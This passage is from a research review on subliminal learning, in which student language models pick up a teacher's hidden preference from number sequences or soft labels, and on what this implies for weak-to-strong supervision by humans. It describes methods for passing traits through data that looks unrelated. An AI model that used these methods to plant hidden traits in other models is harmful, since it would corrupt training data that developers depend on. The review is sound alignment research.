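The soft labels gave the student much more direct evidence of the preference. Even in text without animals, the teacher gave a probability for "bear" at every position, and words related to bears were among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. To check how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens that name animals in a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but remained above the controls, and transfer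 from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

Most of the transfer between these two models therefore seems to have come from probabilities that visibly favoured the animal. A student can learn from those without sharing its teacher's lineage. The remaining, hidden transfer may still depend on shared lineage, but the evidence for this is one small comparison. The teachers and the training text also differed between the two kinds of experiment, so soft labels may not be the only reason the same-model advantage disappeared.

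Transfer was often asymmetric. With number sequences, for example, one retrained copy of Pythia-160M passed its preference strongly to two other copies but took on little from either. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different stages of a model's pretraining. Multiplying one factor for the teacher checkpoint by one for the student checkpoint accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in transfer between Pythia checkpoints. Some models may therefore pass on or acquire preferences easily, whichever model they are paired with.

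### Whether shared starting weights are required

In August 2026, two months before the study by Tang and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe argued that shared starting weights are required. They proposed that a preference affects a teacher's numbers through accidental links in the teacher's weights rather than meaningful associations, such as the link between cats and nine lives, so a student could decode the numbers only if it had the same accidental links.

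One experiment tested whether transfer relies on meaningful associations by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. If it does, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, with the noise, the preference shifted 1.9 times as much in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B.

This supports their account of how the signal passes from teacher to student, but it doesn't establish that shared starting weights are necessary, because teacher and student were identical in every run. Their argument also assumes that separate models don't develop the same links by learning from similar data. Testing this assumption requires a student that differs from its teacher.

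The links vary a lot between models. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers without any teacher, leaving selected numbers out of the training objective. They could change a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models made with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order.

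Tang and colleagues found that the signal can also lie partly in how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained within Pythia-160M models, but only 5% to 36% within OLMo-1B models. If two models happen to associate some of the same numbers with an animal, a preference for that animal could pass between them this way, but weakly.

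Other studies disagree about whether number sequences work across families at all:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. After training on OLMo's numbers, for instance, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama 3.1 8B student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers.

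Differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement. In the Pythia experiments, same-model transfer usually peaked between 3,750 and 12,500 steps, while average transfer between different models was still rising at 25,000. A shorter experiment could therefore miss transfer between different models. Training for that long also made the Pythia students somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the largest effects may not appear in practice.

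The data can contain the signal even when transfer fails. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used a search method to reconstruct the teacher's instructions from its number sequences. The method sometimes recovered the preferred animal even though ordinary finetuning had not passed on the preference. Training only the student's embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each token, produced transfer in models that had shown none.

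Together, the results contradict the strict claim that transfer requires shared starting weights. They support the weaker claim that, when the student sees only numbers, transfer is far stronger and more reliable if the student and teacher are the same model.

### From preferences to mistakes in weak labels

A weak label on a yes-or-no question is more like the probability for "bear" than a list of random numbers. If the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the mistake is in the label itself, and any student can learn it. Researchers often use soft labels in weak-to-strong training too. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage with soft labels when teacher and student were the same model, and model family had little effect with number sequences when the teacher was smaller. These results suggest that a student would copy about as many mistakes from an unrelated supervisor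 as from a related one. The 12 pairs that Goel and colleagues trained, leaving out phi-2, showed the same pattern on test questions.

The inference is indirect, however. Little in a base model's pretraining conflicts with a preference for bears, but a strong student's pretraining often conflicts with a wrong weak label. Whether the student copies the mistake depends on how much the label influences it relative to what it learned in pretraining, and lineage could affect that balance without affecting how preferences pass between models. Thousands of weak labels could also carry a hidden signal in the pattern of the supervisor's confidence, and the signal's effect on the student might depend on lineage, as the effect of number sequences does.

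*Beyond Owls* (2026) studied letter counting, a skill and so closer to what weak supervision is meant to improve. A version of Qwen3.6-35B that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to about 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on these answers made the original Qwen model better at counting letters, though still far worse than its teacher. A Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, so the skill did not transfer between families in that test. However, the teacher was much better at the task than the student, whereas in weak-to-strong training the teacher is the weaker model.

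The experiments also leave out supervisors pruned from the student, as Llama 3.2 3B was from Llama 3.1 8B. Such pairs may fall somewhere between the same-model and different-size cases. The theorem doesn't determine where, because the pruned network no longer has the same set of weights as the original.

### How much pretraining the student needs

A student's own pretraining can limit what it learns from any teacher. In the soft-label experiments with Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues found that a teacher from step 2,000 of pretraining could pass on a preference to fully pretrained students, but fully pretrained teachers passed on almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. Students became able to take on a preference between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps.

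In May 2026, Yao and colleagues examined the same question for weak-to-strong gains. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and their supervisors included Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which of two answers people would judge more helpful or more harmless. The researchers froze each checkpoint and trained only a final layer on the weak labels, making one pass through the data and using five random seeds.

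Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Accuracy rose at later checkpoints and eventually fluctuated around a plateau. Pythia's public checkpoints are concentrated near the start of training, so the first 15 end at about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. Pythia-160M became able to take on a preference at a similar point, although the models differ greatly in size and the tasks have little in common.

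In their theory, Yao and colleagues represent pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. The student starts from that direction and has to learn the true one from weak labels. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the true one, typically to within about half a degree in 10,000 dimensions. On the difficult kind of task they study, a student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels, so the strong ceiling falls below the supervisor's performance.

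The proof guarantees progress only if the student starts very close to the true direction. The limit ranges from 0.6° to 6.1° across the three kinds of network for which it was calculated. In simulations, students succeeded from as far away as about 50°. With much longer training, students that had overtaken the supervisor drifted back towards its level of error.

Yao and colleagues point to theoretical papers in which students improve without pretraining, for instance through stronger regularization, as in Moniri and Hassani's result. But they claim that in practice large language models depend on pretraining for reliable gains.

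They also tested how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concepts from each checkpoint's features. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the classifier's performance accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy and predicted it better than how well the checkpoint predicted text. This relationship is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on the same frozen features. Finetuning the whole network might weaken it.

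The study shows that the amount of pretraining matters, but it doesn't show whether shared pretraining does, because the supervisors came from the students' own series. All Pythia models also share a data order, so a later student checkpoint has both learned more and seen more of its supervisor's training text. Supervising the Pythia checkpoints with OLMo-1B, after matching its accuracy to Pythia-1B's, would help separate the effect of more pretraining from that of shared pretraining.

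## Whether human supervisors' errors overlap with a model's

A person and a language model share no starting weights, tokenizer or training run, so experiments that vary those things can't show how a student would respond to human labels. A more direct approach is to give people and models the same questions and compare their mistakes. Vision researchers have done this for years, and a few studies now do it for language models. When studies compared models with both people and other models, the models' mistakes were usually more similar to those of other models. But none of these studies trained a student on the human answers, so they cover only part of what determines the student's gain.

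### Image classifiers and people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, the chance-corrected measure on which CAPA is based. They compared image classifiers with ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On those pictures, error consistency was:

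| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

CORnet-S was designed to imitate the primate visual system, yet its errors were no more human than those of ResNet-50, a standard network.

Klein and colleagues later interpreted the error consistency of two equally accurate classifiers as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. Two people therefore behaved as if one had copied a third of the other's results, and the two networks as if one had copied about 70%.

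All the networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this shared training data mattered more than network design. It compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on versions of the photographs redrawn in the style of paintings.

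| Test pictures | Same data, different design | Different data, same design |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Painting style | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Outlines | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Networks trained on the same data made more similar mistakes in every row, although the difference was small for silhouettes. The researchers suspected that these networks find the same shortcuts in their training pictures. The painting-style row probably exaggerates the effect, because one of the two ResNets had trained on pictures of that kind. It was presumably much more accurate on them, and unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency can be.

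The same study compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered picture. Average consistency with people ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored highest. People were more consistent with each other than models were with people, by roughly 0.2. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals, this gap held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

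Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 kinds of picture, just as a strong student would be more accurate than its human supervisor. The gap in consistency was large on these 12, and more accurate models didn't make more human-like mistakes. On the other five, where people did better, more accurate models were also more human-like. Part of that trend may be arithmetic, because the highest possible consistency rises as a model's accuracy approaches a person's.

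The gap has narrowed in recent models, though not evenly. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on web-scale data, models' consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.49. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 scored below that, with a median of about 0.38. The other four, all closed commercial models, scored between 0.54 and 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

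Eighty pictures are too few to rank the best models, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human level. But a model can clearly exceed human accuracy and still make human-like mistakes on the questions it gets wrong, so greater capability does not automatically lead to low overlap with people's errors.

### Puzzles and exam questions

Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, so the relevant comparison is between how much a human's errors overlap with a model's and how much two models' errors overlap. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, measured both on 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

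The correlation between people's and models' success rates on each puzzle was 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlation between models was 0.49 to 0.82. However, there were only two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the model-model pairs compared GPT-OSS-120B with itself, because it was included three times with different amounts of reasoning.

People and models found different puzzles hard, but they went wrong in similar ways. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched a rule that coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the puzzle's first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues used a language model to search for small changes to the correct rule that would reproduce each wrong answer. They found such a change for 49% of the human mistakes they analysed and for 51% to 63% of the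 models' mistakes. In both groups, the most common fault was basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it was.

They also trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from model mistakes using the changes that reproduced each mistake. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But language models from a single family proposed the changes and sorted them into types, which could have made human and model mistakes look more alike than they were.

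Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared the wrong answers that students and language models choose. They used 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students, and tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%.

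Whether this rate is high depends on how often students who answer wrongly choose the most common wrong answer themselves. In an example the researchers use to explain their method, 30%, 20% and 15% of students pick the three wrong options, so a student who is wrong picks the most common one $30/65$, or 46%, of the time. If real questions resemble this example, the models, when wrong, chose the most common wrong answer about as often as students did.

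The overlap was lower when the models judged each answer's text without seeing the alternatives. They then chose the students' most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from comparing answers, and might disappear on questions without answer options.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also reports that people and language models respond similarly to individual everyday reasoning problems, including pairs of problems that differ by a single word. The researchers considered whether some participants had used a language model to answer, which would make the overlap look higher than it is. This problem now affects any comparison that uses people recruited online.

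### Model errors in human forecasts

If supervisors consult language models before judging something, their errors could come to resemble a student model's, even if they didn't at first. Spiro looked for this in Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast from before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

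The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving towards the truth as news arrived, so Spiro fitted

$$\text{change} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{outcome} - \text{old forecast}) + \beta_2(\text{model forecast} - \text{old forecast})$$

$\beta_2$ is how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecast, as a fraction of the distance to it, after allowing for movement towards the outcome. The estimate was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. This is compatible with no influence, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

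An effect is also unlikely because ChatGPT had been out for only about two months by February 2023, and the models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o, came out later. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's, so they had little reason to copy a model. The result doesn't show how much an ordinary supervisor's judgements would change after years of using these systems.

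Spiro also compared human and model bias by subject. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Across five subjects, human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

However, the correlation is based on only five subjects and depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions from that period. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Both sets of errors are also calculated from the same outcomes, which can by itself raise the correlation, as in the comparison between models. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant.

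### The case that human supervision would work better

If a person's mistakes overlap less with the student's than a small model's do, the student might filter out more of them, and same-family experiments would underestimate how well students can learn from people. A person's errors may come from tiredness, haste or limits of human perception, which may have no counterpart in the student's features. Athreya and Malladi asked models to count the differently coloured groups of points in a chart. People can tell only about 6 to 12 colours apart, but no group of models showed the same limit.

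Lower overlap would also give the student more to learn. The average results of Goel and colleagues imply an error consistency of about 0.55 between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling model. With the same accuracies, lower consistency would change the picture as follows:

| Error consistency | Supervisor right where the ceiling model is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 21% |
| 0.30 | 48% |
| 0.10 | 69% |

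A person with an error consistency of 0.30 would therefore give correct labels on more than twice as many of the questions the student would otherwise miss. The calculation pools 15 tasks, which raises the starting figure because the supervisor and the ceiling both do worse on the harder tasks. The student would also have to follow those labels, and in the same experiments it gave the right answer on only 42% of such questions.

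The weak point in this argument is the step from low overlap to the conclusion that the student cannot copy the errors, because a student can learn mistakes that it would never make unprompted. The puzzle results suggest that many human mistakes follow simple rules, since a language model could write down the rule behind about half of them once it had seen the answer. Stating a rule after seeing the answer is much easier than picking it up from labels by accident, but these mistakes are clearly not random noise that a student would average out.

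### The case that it would work worse

The opposite worry is that labels from a supervisor that shares the student's pretraining may point clearly to a distinction the student already makes. A person's labels may instead follow a distinction the student never learned, or fall between two that it did.

Suppose the student could interpret its task as judging either whether an answer is correct or whether it sounds authoritative, and the two interpretations give different labels on 300 of 1,000 examples. A related model and a person each label 800 examples correctly, but they mislabel different examples.

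| | Related model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the 300 examples | 75 | 140 |
| Mistakes among the other 700 | 125 | 60 |
| Labels that fit "correct" | 80% | 80% |
| Labels that fit "sounds authoritative" | 65% | 78% |

The related model's labels leave little doubt about the intended task. On the examples where the correct answer is not the one that sounds authoritative, the person's labels favour correctness by only 160 to 140, and chance would reverse that lead in about one sample in eight. The student could then learn to reward answers that sound authoritative, even though the two supervisors were equally accurate.

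Burns and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, which they call imitation saliency. A future model will probably have a clear internal representation of how people behave, whereas today's students may have no features suited to predicting a small model's mistakes. In the example above, a student that predicted what this particular person would say would match 100% of the labels, and one that judged correctness would match 80%. Ordinary training favors predicting the person because that matches more labels. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in current experiments than with human supervisors.

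Burns and colleagues also point out another difference, pretraining leakage, which has more to do with the task than with the supervisor. Human-level answers in their students' pretraining text probably made the ability easy to elicit. A model may learn things that no person has written down only indirectly, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit. Using human supervisors on today's benchmarks would not remove this difference, because the students would still have been pretrained on human answers to similar questions.

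### Human writing as a common origin

Both arguments treat people and language models as more separate than they are. Models don't inherit weights from people, but they learn mainly from what people have written, so they pick up both human distinctions and human misconceptions. A person who believes a popular myth and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of it could make the same mistake for related reasons.

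The worry about concepts is weaker for distinctions that people often make in writing, such as whether something is rude, harmful or convincing. A large language model probably represents these well, and may even represent them better than whatever distinction a badly trained small model uses. The worry is more serious for tasks that people rarely describe, or where they can't explain how they judge.

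But this common origin makes imitation a greater concern. Text contains people's opinions and a great deal of evidence about who holds them and why. A model that has learned from this evidence could predict a supervisor's mistakes even on questions it could answer correctly.

One result from vision suggests that models don't always learn their labeller's pattern of mistakes. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP, whose mistakes were the most human-like in their tests, to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then trained a ResNet-50 on CLIP's probabilities. The network matched CLIP very closely on ordinary photographs, but its mistakes on altered pictures were little more human-like than those of a normal ResNet-50. But CLIP had labelled only unaltered photographs, so its mistakes on altered ones never appeared in the labels, whereas a person supervising a language model would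 make mistakes on the training questions themselves.

### Whether capable systems come to see the world alike

Shared concepts might not require a shared origin. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, they represent the world more similarly, even when their designs and training data differ. To test this, the researchers find each item's closest neighbours within a set, according to each model. Two models are well aligned if many of these neighbours are the same. Better vision models were more aligned with one another. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, better language models were also more aligned with the vision models.

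The proposed explanation is that text and images both record the same world. A representation that has to work for many tasks can take fewer forms, larger networks are better able to find one of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If this is right, then as supervisors and students improve, whether they share a model family should matter less.

The evidence does not fully support the hypothesis. Alignment between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high or low. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can score higher on such measures merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still agreed on which items were close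 neighbours. Developers also tend to use similar web data and designs, which could make models alike regardless of the structure of the world. Models with the same design can still make very different mistakes, as the two ResNets trained on different pictures did.

The hypothesis also concerns capable models, and a weak supervisor is by definition less capable than its student. Taken at face value, the hypothesis implies that a competent person could represent a task more like the student does than a small model from the student's own family would. This would not hold on tasks where the student is far better than any person.

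Experiments can partly show whether convergence extends to people. Athreya and Malladi showed models 500 sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out, counting people's usual choice as correct. None of the seven small open models did better than always naming the same position, which would score 39%. Ten of the 23 closed commercial models beat the best of the 15 image encoders. This fits the idea that more capable systems group objects more like people do. But models that did well on this task often did worse on others, such as judging which of three colours was the odd one out. Model rankings on the study's four tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62, so a model can share some human concepts but not others.

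### Three quantities to measure

For a given task, the direction of the bias depends on three quantities, each compared between a human supervisor and an equally accurate small model:

| Quantity | What it determines | Measurements with people |
|---|---|---|
| Error overlap with the student | How often the supervisor is right where the student would be wrong | Several, mainly for images, puzzles and exam questions |
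| Simulatability of the supervisor's errors | How many avoidable mistakes the student copies | No direct measurement found |
| Overlap in concepts | How clearly the labels point to something the student already represents | Indirect, mainly from judgements of similarity between objects or colours |

The error-overlap measurements mostly involve finished models answering questions on their own. To apply them to weak supervision, researchers would need to measure how much a person's errors overlap with those of the student's strong ceiling on the task the person labels. Low overlap would favour human supervision only if the student also copied few of the person's mistakes and could still infer the intended task from the labels.

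The reward-modelling experiments by Burns and colleagues can't fill the gap in the second row. They used human preferences as the correct answers, so the labels contained no human mistakes by definition. In a footnote, they suggest that future studies could use labels from eight- and nine-year-old children. Such a study could ask children or other non-experts to label questions with known answers, train a small model until it matches their accuracy, and give both sets of labels to the same student. Comparing how many avoidable mistakes the student copied from each set would measure simulatability directly. Comparing the two PGRs would show the direction of the bias on that task.
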